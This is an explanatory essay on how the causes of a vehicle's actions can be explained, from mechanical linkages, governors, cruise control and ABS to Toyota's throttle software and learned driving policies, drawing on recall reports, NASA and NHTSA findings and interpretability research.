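# Explainability in fixed-function vehicle control and in learned driving policies

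## What it means for a vehicle's control to be explainable

A vehicle's control is explainable to the degree that people can establish why the vehicle braked, steered, sped up or did nothing. For most of the car's history, engineers chose how a throttle linkage or a cruise-control circuit would respond to its inputs, so anyone with the drawings could trace a response back to its cause. Such equipment is called fixed-function because its designers set its behaviour in hardware or written logic, with no training involved. Many newer cars rely in part, and some almost wholly, on neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas that a computer fits to recorded examples. Nobody writes down the rule that such a network ends up following, so the design documents are no longer enough to establish why the car acted as it did.

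### Two cases of braking on a clear road

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically complained that, at highway speed with cruise control or another driver-assistance function on, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. When NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026, it had about 25,900 incident reports and no crashes on file, and it judged the demonstrated hazard to be low (NHTSA, 2026).

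The closing summary of NHTSA's investigation lists circumstances associated with the braking. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data lined up with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaint counts are a poor guide to how often the cars actually braked, however, because NHTSA observed that complaints had coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. Tesla's engineers may well know what they changed and why it helped, but the public summary doesn't identify any part of the software, trained or hand-written, as the source.

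A similar complaint about cars from Acura, a Honda brand, ended differently. According to Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-301* (2015), the company heard in November 2013 of a car in Japan that was hit from behind by another vehicle after its automatic emergency brake came on with nothing ahead. Engineers found nothing wrong with the returned parts and could not reproduce the fault in 94 test drives. After a second complaint in June 2014, they reproduced it that October and by November had traced it to a step in the programmed logic called "short-distance combining processing", together with an "incorrectly recognized target". The fault appeared when the car drove alongside an iron fence while another vehicle accelerated in front of it. Honda recalled 19,502 cars in the United States and had dealers update the software.

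NHTSA treats the Tesla slowing as distinct from automatic emergency braking, which can be much more violent. In its investigation of emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the fault. The relevant difference for defining explainability is that Honda could say under what conditions its cars would not have braked, while nobody can do so for the Teslas from the public file.

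### Explanation as a statement of causes

An explanation of a vehicle's action is a true statement of causes that supports a counterfactual of the form "without X, the vehicle would not have done Y." Honda's account supports several, since the brake would have stayed off if any one of the fence, the accelerating car or the combining step had been absent. The statement "sunny, with shadows" does not support a counterfactual until someone shows that the same car on the same road holds its speed when it is cloudy.

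Both halves of the definition come from philosophy. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts David Lewis's view that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". The counterfactual half follows the interventionist theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out in detail. On that theory, C causes E if some intervention that affects E only through C would change E or its probability. An explanation then needs a general relation, E = f(C), and the actual value, C = c, which together imply the outcome. It must also correctly state how E would have differed if C had taken another value.

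Suppose a car brakes whenever d/v is less than 2 seconds, where d is the distance to a detected object in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the ratio is 1.5 seconds, so the car brakes. At 50 metres and the same speed, the ratio would be 2.5 seconds, and the car would not brake. The rule doesn't use the object's colour, so colour is not part of the explanation for why the car braked.

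Relations of this kind hold only over some range. A spring, for example, stops obeying Hooke's law when stretched too far. Honda faced a similar problem. After finding the cause in Japan, its engineers still had to compare the system's specifications with driving conditions in other countries before deciding on an American recall.

Explanations also differ in depth. Automotive Fleet's *Faulty Auto Braking Spurs Avalon, Lexus Recall* (2015) covers about 31,000 Toyota and Lexus cars whose pre-collision system could mistake a steel joint or plate in the road for an object. The plate explains the braking, since the car would not have braked without it, but this explanation leaves out the steps between input and output. Honda's engineers, by contrast, could identify an intermediate step, so they had something to rewrite.

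### Who asks, and what they need

People who ask "why did it brake?" nearly always have an unrealised alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If the foil is holding its speed, the answer is the fence and the accelerating car. If the foil is sounding a buzzer and leaving the matter to the driver, the answer is that the designers gave the system authority over the brakes. Miller finds that people want one or two causes picked out of a very long list, and that a good explainer picks them based on what the listener already knows. Miller also takes from Daniel Dennett a distinction between "how come?", which asks for a process, and "what for?", which asks for a purpose, and both questions can be answered for a designed brake.

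*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the audience for explanations into end-users, technical staff, and a combined group of regulators and insurers. To compare old and new vehicles, it helps to consider the occupant, the engineer, the investigator and the regulator separately.

An occupant needs a cause stated in ordinary language, preferably soon enough to decide whether to override the car. Acura's (2015) public announcement described a vehicle ahead travelling near a metal guard rail or fence, and left out the combining step. This was sensible, since a driver can watch for fences but can do nothing about a subroutine. An engineer needs an explanation that includes the subroutine.

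An investigator has to explain a single event, perhaps without a witness. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone. The investigator has to reconstruct what the vehicle detected and which road rules it acted on at that place and time, and can use the usual behavior of such cars only as background.

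A regulator assesses a whole fleet, so NHTSA could close its Tesla investigation without identifying a cause once it judged the hazard low and reports had dwindled. The agency added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) included the hazard judgement and the report counts, but an owner could not learn from them why a particular car had braked on a particular afternoon.

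### Safe, predictable and deterministic

Explainability is separate from safety and predictability, though the three are easy to confuse. The Acura fault had a clear explanation but was unsafe. It was also hard to predict, and 94 test drives passed without incident. A behaviour can also be predictable without being explained. A commuter who notices that the car slows under the same bridge every bright morning can predict when it will happen again without knowing why. In the Tesla case, a regulator judged a behaviour to be low-risk, although the public file did not include its cause.

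A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A trained network with fixed weights can meet that standard, but replaying a camera frame and getting the same command doesn't explain why the network produced it. A fault that seems random can still be explained. A relay with pitted contacts may stick once in several hundred operations, at random as far as the owner can tell, yet a mechanic who finds the pitting has explained the fault. The pitting counts as an explanation under the interventionist theory because a cause only has to change the probability of its effect.

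### Driving policies, written and learned

A driving policy maps what the vehicle senses to what it does, written a = π(o), where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. The two-second braking rule above is a small policy that a person wrote. A learned policy is one that a computer has fitted to data.

*Glass-Box Automated Driving* (Bellone, Sell and Soe, 2025) uses a simple chart to describe how a driving policy can be learned from a good driver. Each dot pairs a recorded situation, on one axis, with the action the driver took, on the other. A curve drawn as close to the dots as possible then gives the action for a new situation. Training is the search for the curve's adjustable numbers, written θ. One common method chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ)², over all the recorded pairs, where π_θ(oᵢ) is the curve's action for situation oᵢ and aᵢ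 is the driver's action.

If a learned policy's only input is the gap to the car ahead and its only output is a target speed, its parameters θ may be just a slope and an intercept. Anyone can read the slope as the increase in target speed, in kilometres per hour, for each extra metre of gap. Fitting a policy to data therefore does not by itself make it hard to understand. With camera images, the inputs are the brightness values of a great many pixels, and θ consists of millions or billions of numbers with no individual meaning.

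Bellone and colleagues list four reasons the curve's output can differ from the best action: measurement error, a curve too simple for the real relationship, an unfamiliar situation, and a change in operating conditions since training. The person in the car can't tell these causes apart, because the car brakes in every case. Bellone and colleagues hold that engineers can investigate such an error "if, and only if" the system is fully interpretable. That claim is too strong, because a tester can learn something about a closed system by varying its inputs one at a time, although this is slow and yields the shallower kind of explanation.

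### Faithful and plausible explanations

When nobody can read the cause of a vehicle's action from its design, an explanation has to come from another source and may be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

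A car might slow near a crossing and display the words "slowing for pedestrian". Even if there is a pedestrian and slowing is the right thing to do, the network may have responded to the brake lights of the car in front. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a correct argument for the action from a description of how the model reached it. A counterfactual test can tell the two apart by removing only the pedestrian from the image and checking whether the car still slows.

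Asking passengers whether they find the vehicle's message convincing does not test whether it is faithful to how the vehicle made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted, even though those words played no part in any answer. So even a measurable benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

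In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user cannot tell which. Even close agreement on outputs is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but conclude only that researchers should establish how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. This standard seems more usable for an engineer, since a method that works in motorway traffic and fails at junctions is still useful if its limits are known. It helps an investigator less, because the one event under investigation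 may be one that the method explains wrongly.

### Four conditions for being explainable by construction

Rudin's remedy is to build models that need no separate explainer, by restricting their form so that they respect causality, physical limits or other knowledge of the field. The equivalent in a vehicle is a system explainable by construction, where people can read the cause of any output from the design itself. Four conditions make that possible:

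1. The system consists of parts with known functions.
2. The quantities that pass between the parts have names and units, such as a gap in metres or a speed in metres per second.
3. A written specification sets out the intended behaviour.
4. Engineers can trace a fault to a particular part.

The list is a tool for comparing vehicles from different periods, and no standard prescribes it. Its closest precedent is the three-level account of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a single solution.

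Conditions 1 and 2 restate decomposability in engineering terms. They require names and units because access to the arithmetic is not enough to make a controller explainable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's headings but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A trained network nearly meets that definition, since anyone who has the file can inspect each multiplication, though they will learn very little from doing so.

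Conditions 3 and 4 come more from engineering practice. Without a specification, engineers cannot tell whether a given braking event was a fault or the intended response to an unusual situation. Tracing matters because it leads to a repair, and Rudin warns that adding an explainer to a black box gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

The list omits simulatability because requiring it would exclude nearly all modern vehicle software, hand-written or not. Lipton cautions that an unwieldy set of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Systems therefore meet the conditions to different degrees, and size counts against a system even when each part is clear. Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is best supported for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, and raw camera pixels are not data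 of this kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that someone must check any claim that a system is "inherently interpretable", and this applies to cars as much as to language software. Engineers traced the fault in Honda's braking logic to a named step, but it took them just over eleven months from the first complaint.

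## Mechanical linkages and fixed control logic, 1900s to 1990s

A mechanic could often find the cause of a brake problem on a 1950s car in an afternoon, because only a handful of parts connected the pedal to the wheels and the mechanic could look at each one.

### From the driver's hands and feet to the wheels

In rack-and-pinion steering, the steering wheel turns a shaft with a small gear, the pinion, at its lower end. The pinion pushes a toothed bar, the rack, left or right. A rod at each end of the rack moves an arm on the wheel carrier, and the front wheels swivel. With a steering ratio of 16 to 1, turning the steering wheel by 32 degrees swivels the front wheels by about 2 degrees.

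A throttle cable is simpler still. The accelerator pedal pulls a steel cable that rotates a flat plate in the engine's air intake. The further the plate opens, the more air enters, and the carburettor adds fuel to match. When the driver releases the pedal, a spring closes the plate. If the engine keeps racing, the likely causes are a sticking cable, a broken spring or a jammed plate. The mechanic can run a counterfactual test with just a pair of pliers, by unhooking the cable at the engine end. If the plate then snaps shut, the spring and plate are sound and the fault is in the cable or the pedal.

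The torque of a hydraulic brake can be calculated from the properties of its parts. Suppose the driver presses the pedal with 300 newtons and the pedal's leverage multiplies this by four, so that 1,200 newtons act on a piston of 3 square centimetres. The pressure in the brake fluid is then 4 megapascals. The same pressure acts on a 20-square-centimetre piston at the wheel and squeezes two pads against the brake disc with 8,000 newtons each. If the pads have a friction coefficient of 0.4 and sit 0.12 metres from the axle, the braking torque is 2 × 0.4 × 8,000 × 0.12 = 768 newton-metres. Each part also fails in its own way. Air in the fluid makes the pedal spongy because air compresses, while a leak lets the pedal sink.

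Linkages like these meet the four conditions for being explainable by construction with almost no effort from their designers, but the drawings describe a new car, and heat and wear change how a car behaves. Brake pads grip less when they are very hot. If the coefficient of friction falls to 0.25 on a long descent, the same push on the pedal produces only 480 newton-metres of braking torque, and the driver feels the brakes fade. A worn steering joint leaves free play, so the first few degrees of steering do nothing, and the exact position of the front wheels depends on which way the driver last turned. The mechanic has to take hold of the wheel and feel for the play, since no drawing records how much play a particular car has.

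### Governors and Teetor's pedal

Unlike a linkage, which only transmits the driver's command, a governor responds to the resulting engine speed. James Watt adapted the device from windmills to steam engines in the late 1780s. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The American carmaker Peerless used the same principle in 1908 to keep an engine's speed steady uphill and downhill.

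*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) shows that a governed engine runs a little slower under a heavier load, although textbooks commonly describe the governor as keeping speed constant. The angle of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed and sets the valve opening. The valve can stay further open only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. Anyone can derive this shortcoming from the design without running the engine.

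Feedback makes it harder to explain why a governor's valve moved, because the engine's speed affects the valve and the valve affects the speed. Weinberger addresses this circularity by separating timescales, using the example of a bathtub with the tap running. If someone widens the drain, the outflow rises within a minute. Ten minutes later it matches the inflow again, and only the water's depth has changed. The drain's width therefore explains the outflow at first but not later. The governor works the same way. Just after the load increases, the valve opens because the engine has slowed. Once the engine has settled, the load determines how much steam flows. Both explanations are correct, so an engineer has to establish which moment the question is about.

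Motorists around 1950 could also buy a device with no feedback. The Henry Ford's *Automatic Accelerator Control Kit, circa 1950* describes a ratchet that held the accelerator in one position until the driver pressed the brake. A car with this kit slowed on hills because nothing adjusted the accelerator in response to the car's speed.

Ralph Teetor, a blind engineer who ran a piston-ring company in Indiana, patented a device in August 1950 that makes the accelerator pedal resist the driver's foot. *Speed control device for resisting operation of the accelerator*, available in full on Google Patents, describes the mechanism in enough detail for a reader to follow every step. The speedometer cable spins a set of weights. As the car gains speed, the weights swing outward against a spring and raise a small valve inside the hollow rod of a piston. The other end of the rod lies under the accelerator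 pedal. Once the pedal has pushed the rod down past the valve, suction from the engine's air intake acts on the piston, and the driver feels the pedal push back. A dial on the dashboard tightens the spring, so the car must go faster to raise the valve by the same amount.

When the car climbs a hill, it slows a little, the weights move in and the valve drops, so the driver can press the pedal further before meeting resistance. On the way down the opposite happens. A driver who wants to overtake presses harder. With Teetor's device, the driver can therefore feel when the car has reached the speed on the dial, because that is what makes the pedal stiffen.

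The first good working model of Teetor's cruise control, in 1949, could not hold a speed by itself. His grandson recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *The Sightless Visionary Who Invented Cruise Control* that Teetor worried drivers would fall asleep. A later version added a motor that maintained the speed until the driver tapped the brake, and Chrysler began selling it in 1958.

### The arithmetic of electronic cruise control

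Electronics replaced the weights and springs with a control law, which is a formula that turns measurements into a command. Daniel Wisner, an engineer at RCA, filed patents on an electronic cruise control in 1968, and Motorola put the design on a chip in the late 1980s. A standard form of the law is

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the throttle opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and e is the error, the set speed minus the actual speed. The base throttle u₀ is roughly what the car needs on a level road. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers, called gains, that the designers choose. The integral adds up the error over time.

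Take a set speed of 30 metres per second, an actual speed of 28, a Kp of 0.05, a Ki of 0.005, an accumulated error of 10 metres and a base throttle of 0.20. (These gains make the arithmetic easy and do not come from a production car.)

| Term | Calculation | Throttle | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, u₀ | fixed | 0.20 | Holding 30 m/s on a level road takes about this much |
| Proportional, Kp·e | 0.05 × 2 | 0.10 | The car is now 2 m/s too slow |
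| Integral, Ki·∫e dt | 0.005 × 10 | 0.05 | The car has been too slow for a while |
| Total | | 0.35 | |

The accumulated error is a speed multiplied by a time, so it is measured in metres. It means the car is 10 metres behind where it would be if it had held 30 metres per second throughout.

Anyone can work out a counterfactual by hand. If the car were doing 29 metres per second and were still 10 metres behind, the proportional term would be 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the throttle opening would be 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30. The 1 metre per second difference in speed therefore accounts for 0.05 of the actual opening.

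The controller needs its integral term because the other two terms cannot hold the speed on a hill. In a simple model from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a car travelling at 20 metres per second uses a throttle of about 0.17 and needs roughly 0.52 more on a 4-degree slope. A controller with only a proportional term and a gain of 0.5 can supply this extra throttle only while an error persists, so the car settles about 1 metre per second too slow, much like an engine on Watt's governor. Early users of such controllers corrected the base term by hand, whereas integral action corrects it automatically. If the throttle and the error have both settled at constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral would keep changing and so would the throttle.

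On the same hill with the integral included, the car returns to its set speed, the proportional term falls to zero, and the integral term supplies all of the extra 0.52. An engineer reading the controller at that point sees the slope's effect recorded only as accumulated past error. A headwind, a trailer or a dragging brake would produce much the same number. Caltech's *Cruise control* shows a simulated car reaching its set speed within about five seconds even when its mass varies by a factor of three. This robustness is the main advantage of feedback, since the designers don't need to know the load. It also limits the explanation, because an engineer can use the three terms to trace how the controller arrived at the throttle opening, but not to identify what outside the car made it necessary.

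The integral term can also make a car overshoot its set speed, a fault engineers call integral windup. Åström and Murray simulate a car that reaches a 6-degree hill after 5 seconds. The hill is at first too steep for the engine to hold the set speed, even at full throttle. While the error persists, the integral grows and the controller commands more throttle than is available. The car is back at its set speed at 25 seconds, but the accumulated error keeps the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots and does not settle until 40 seconds. To the driver, the car seems to accelerate for no reason, but engineers can see the fault in a plot of the integral term. They prevent it by feeding the difference between the commanded and available throttle back into the integrator, which stops the integral from growing once the throttle is fully open.

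### The anti-lock brake cycle

Cruise control has one formula. An anti-lock braking system (ABS), which Bosch brought into widespread production in 1978, has a sequence of rules for keeping the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. The quantity that matters is wheel slip,

λ = (v − ωR) / v

where v is the car's speed, ω is the wheel's rate of rotation in radians per second and R is its radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. If the car is doing 20 metres per second and the rim of the wheel is doing 17, the slip is 3/20, or 15 percent. On most hard surfaces, braking grip is greatest at a slip of roughly 10 to 20 percent and then declines.

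That decline makes wheels lock suddenly. The brake applies a torque that slows the wheel, while the road applies one that keeps it turning.

J·dω/dt = μ(λ)·N·R − T

J is the wheel's resistance to changes in rotation, μ(λ) is the grip at slip λ, N is the weight on the wheel and T is the brake torque. The earlier brake applies 768 newton-metres, here to a wheel of radius 0.3 metres that carries 4,000 newtons. On a dry road with a peak grip of 0.9, the road can supply up to 1,080 newton-metres, so the wheel keeps rolling. On a wet road with a peak grip of 0.5, it can supply only 600. If J is 1 kilogram-metre squared, the shortfall of 168 newton-metres slows the rim at about 50 metres per second squared, ten times as fast as the car can slow on that surface. At that rate, a wheel whose rim was moving at 20 metres per second would stop in 0.4 seconds. In practice it stops sooner, because grip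 falls as slip rises.

Sharp deceleration of the wheel is therefore an early sign of locking, and the rules use it. A 1997 Subaru service manual, preserved in Operation CHARM's *ABS Control Cycle Curves*, describes the cycle as six points with named thresholds.

| Point | What the control module detects | Command to the brake |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wheel deceleration passes b0 | Hold the pressure and start estimating the car's speed |
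| B | Wheel speed falls below that estimate by a set proportion | Release |
| C | The wheel speeds up again, and its acceleration passes b10 | Hold |
| D | Its acceleration passes a second threshold, b20 | Reapply |
| E | Its acceleration drops back below b20 | Alternate between hold and reapply at a fixed interval |
| F | Wheel deceleration passes b0 again | Release at once |

Two valves per brake circuit carry out the commands. Saab WIS Online's *ABS modulation* describes a comparable system, in which pressure builds when the inlet valve is open and the outlet valve is closed. Closing both valves holds the pressure, and opening the outlet valve while a pump returns the fluid releases it.

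A deceleration beyond b0 leads to a hold at A but a release at F because the response also depends on what happened earlier in the stop. At the start of braking, a wheel can pass the threshold briefly while it still has grip to spare, and releasing the brake then would lengthen the stopping distance. By F, the wheel has already come close to locking once. To explain a release, an engineer therefore needs the wheel's recent history as well as the current reading, as with the integral in cruise control.

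An engineer can trace each of the following anti-lock braking behaviours to a specific rule, but drivers were given none of this information. A driver who presses the pedal with the same 300 newtons on a wet road as on a dry one the day before feels the pedal shudder as the pump pushes fluid back, hears a grinding noise, and senses that the car is braking less hard than expected. A driver new to this may well conclude that the brakes have failed and release the pedal. Saab's system also applies the same pressure to both rear brakes, set by whichever wheel is slipping more, so a rear wheel on clean tarmac loses braking force when the other is on ice. On gravel or loose snow, the car may take longer to stop than it would with locked wheels, which dig in and push up a wedge of loose material.

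The engineer has more difficulty explaining why b0 has the value it has. By 2008, three decades of refinements had left the conventional rules with "hundreds of trimming parameters" that took a great deal of time to tune (Choi 2008, *Antilock Brake System With a Continuous Wheel Slip Control*). Tyres are the main reason, because their grip changes with load and age. The control module also cannot directly measure the road surface or the car's true speed. Choi notes that gravel and wet Jennite, a slippery sealant used on test tracks, have similar peak grip but reach it at very different amounts of slip. In a simulation of a surface with a sharp peak, aiming for a slip of 0.05 when the best value was 0.02 lost as much as 10 percent of the available grip. No single threshold suits every surface, so engineers settled on values that worked acceptably on the test track. Each number had a name and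 a known function, but the justification for many of the values was a record of tests.

### How engineers located faults

Engineers had methods for tracing failures from a part to its consequences and from a consequence back to the parts. To trace from part to consequence, they used failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military formalised in 1949 and Ford brought into carmaking in the 1970s. Analysts list every part, every way it can fail, and the effects of each failure.

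If the wire to an ABS's front-left wheel speed sensor breaks, the module reads a wheel speed of zero. With the car at 20 metres per second, the slip formula gives (20 − 0)/20 = 1, a fully locked wheel, and the rules would release the brake on a wheel that is rolling normally. Having found this on paper, the designers add a check that switches off the anti-lock function and lights a warning lamp if one sensor reads zero while the other three show that the car is moving. The ordinary hydraulic brakes keep working. Teams commonly ranked such failures by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. A broken sensor wire might score 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 and a brake pipe that corrodes out of sight 10 × 2 × 7 = 140, so the pipe gets attention first. Because the scores are judgements, the product is less exact than it looks.

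The module also stores a diagnostic trouble code when a check of this kind fails. Early codes differed between manufacturers, and mechanics often read them by counting flashes of a dashboard lamp. From the 1996 model year, US rules required a standard set for faults that affect emissions, and manufacturers used the same format elsewhere in the car. In C0035, for example, the C stands for chassis and the number identifies the front-left wheel speed sensor or its circuit. A dead sensor, a chafed wire and a corroded plug can all trigger this code, so the mechanic then measures the resistance across the sensor and along the wire. A connector that fails only on bumpy roads may pass every measurement in the workshop.

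Fault tree analysis runs the other way. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and asks what could produce it, joining causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all must occur. Suppose a cruise control has two ways to let go of the throttle when the driver brakes. A switch on the pedal sends an electrical cancel signal, and a separate valve on the pedal lets air into the vacuum unit that holds the throttle open. With invented probabilities for each press of the brake, the tree looks like this:

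- Cruise control holds the throttle open after the driver brakes (AND)
  - The electrical cancel fails (OR)
    - The switch sticks: 1.0 × 10⁻⁴
    - The wire breaks: 0.6 × 10⁻⁴
    - The control module ignores the signal: 0.4 × 10⁻⁴
  - The air valve stays shut: 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

For rare events, the probabilities under OR approximately add, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the electrical branch. The probabilities of independent causes under AND multiply, so the unwanted event has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. After an incident, an investigator can use the same tree to narrow the search, because the air valve must have failed, along with at least one of three other things.

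The multiplication is valid only if the two branches fail independently. If the switch and the valve share a bracket, and the bracket bends so that neither moves with the pedal, both fail together. If the probability of this is one in a million, it is fifty times as likely as everything else in the tree combined, and an analyst who omits the bracket greatly underestimates the risk. Software made such omissions harder to rule out, and experts disputed the causes of later vehicle software failures at length.

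### What was left to the driver

These methods worked because the systems had few inputs and a narrow task. Cruise control needs the car's speed, the set speed and a few switches. Clemson University lists one type of sensor for anti-lock brakes, a wheel speed sensor. With so few signals, engineers could write down what each one meant, its plausible range and what to do when it was missing.

Neither system had any input for a lane, a pedestrian or the car ahead. If a driver on cruise control ran into a stationary lorry, the control law was enough to explain what the car did. The throttle stayed where it was because the speed matched the setting. The engineering drawings did not cover the driver's judgement, so they could not explain why nobody braked. Bellone and colleagues similarly argue that an automated car's low-level controllers for speed and steering can be fully explainable, and that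 the difficulty lies in dealing with other road users, whose behaviour is hard to model.

Drivers also had to know when the assumptions behind a control law no longer held. A cruise control that measures speed at the wheels or the transmission cannot detect whether the car is gripping the road or sliding on ice, and some older cars kept applying throttle in a skid. Michigan warns drivers not to use cruise control on ice or snow, so drivers have to notice those conditions themselves.

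## Fixed software that was hard to explain, 1980s to 2010s

From the 1980s on, carmakers moved control of the engine, brakes and transmission into software. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure of 70 to 100 electronic control units in a modern car, each a small computer that runs a function such as braking or fuel injection. It also cites a figure of up to 100 million lines of code in a premium model. Reading that much code at one line a second, eight hours every working day, would take about 14 years. None of the software's behaviour came from training, so in theory an engineer could trace any of it to a written rule.

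### The Camry's electronic throttle

On the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the throttle cable with position sensors on the accelerator pedal, a motor on the throttle plate, and an engine control module whose software connected the sensors to the motor. As a result, a mechanic could no longer isolate a fault by unhooking the cable.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) identified 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas, among those NHTSA had received from 2000 to 2010. Toyota had by then recalled more than seven million vehicles because a floor mat could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. NHTSA brought in NASA in March 2010 to find out whether the electronics could also be at fault.

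NASA's software team spent mid-April to mid-August examining the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, whose engine module ran more than 280,000 lines of code. They used tools that search code for common mistakes, and model checkers, which explore every sequence of states a simplified model can reach. Other engineers tested six cars bought from people who had complained. Strong radio fields slowed or stalled some of the engines but never opened a throttle.

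The engineers did explain one minor fault. In a pedal assembly from a complainant's car, they found a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal of metal, that had grown between the two sensor outputs and partly shorted them. A car with this short can hesitate when the driver presses the pedal slowly and then jump forward, but releasing the pedal closes the throttle. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) attributed two of 831 Camry complaints, and possibly two more, to this kind of short.

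NASA found no electronic cause for Toyota throttles opening wide by themselves. In theory, a precise combination of two sensor faults could still cause it, as could a malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring chip failed to detect. NASA cautioned that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and limited its software finding to the tools it had used. NHTSA left out that limit when it wrote that NASA had found no flaws in the code that would cause unintended acceleration. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood, who went further: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

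NHTSA had evidence for other causes. Except in one case of a trapped pedal, data recorders from the crashes it inspected in 2010 indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and braked late or not at all. The agency concluded that pressing the wrong pedal was the most likely cause of most low-speed incidents, and that floor mats probably caused the few long, high-speed ones.

### What made the code hard to read

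The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, reports that the program had 9,273 global variables, which are stored values that any part of the program can read or change. To explain one of these values, an engineer has to find every place that might have altered it. NASA estimated that checking all the variables by hand, at five to ten minutes each, would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said it had done such a check, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

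A system is explainable by construction only if the quantities passing between its parts have names. The quantities in Toyota's software had names, but the name "sts_flags1" referred to 57 different objects in memory, and one object had 1,002 different names.

In three places, the code also used recursion, with a function calling itself through a chain of other functions. NASA's engineers considered such chains too complex for automatic tools to analyse, and usually too complex for programmers as well. They traced one by hand, because its tables happened to determine the next step at each point, but did not analyse the others.

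### The Bookout trial

In 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in Oklahoma when it sped down an exit ramp and crashed, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that skid marks proved she had braked, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota. In October 2013 a jury found against Toyota, which settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

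In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, presented a possible mechanism to the jury. The engine module ran 24 programs, called tasks, and its operating system kept a record in memory of which ones should run. Changing one bit of that record from 1 to 0 could stop a task while the others kept running.

One task, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open. A separate task read that figure and drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped, the last figure stayed in memory, the motor held the throttle at that position, and the accelerator pedal had no effect. All five of the module's fail-safe modes ran inside Task X, so they stopped too.

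The monitoring chip could still cut engine power, but only after the brake signal changed. A driver who was already touching the brake when Task X stopped therefore had to release it completely before the chip would act. In a vehicle test with cruise control set to 68 mph, a Camry accelerated past 90 mph after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr also identified ways the bit could change. The processor kept temporary data in a 4,096-byte area of memory called the stack, and an overflow could overwrite the operating system's records next to it. Toyota had calculated that the software would use at most 1,688 bytes of the stack, or 41 percent, but Barr calculated 94 percent before counting recursion.

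This is strong evidence that the throttle can stay open if Task X stops. Explaining the crash also requires knowing whether Task X had stopped in Bookout's car, and nobody could establish that it had. Restarting the car cleared any trace. NASA had already observed that the Camry could not capture the state of its software before an incident, and that the main processor could restart in 94 milliseconds without the driver noticing or any recorder storing the event.

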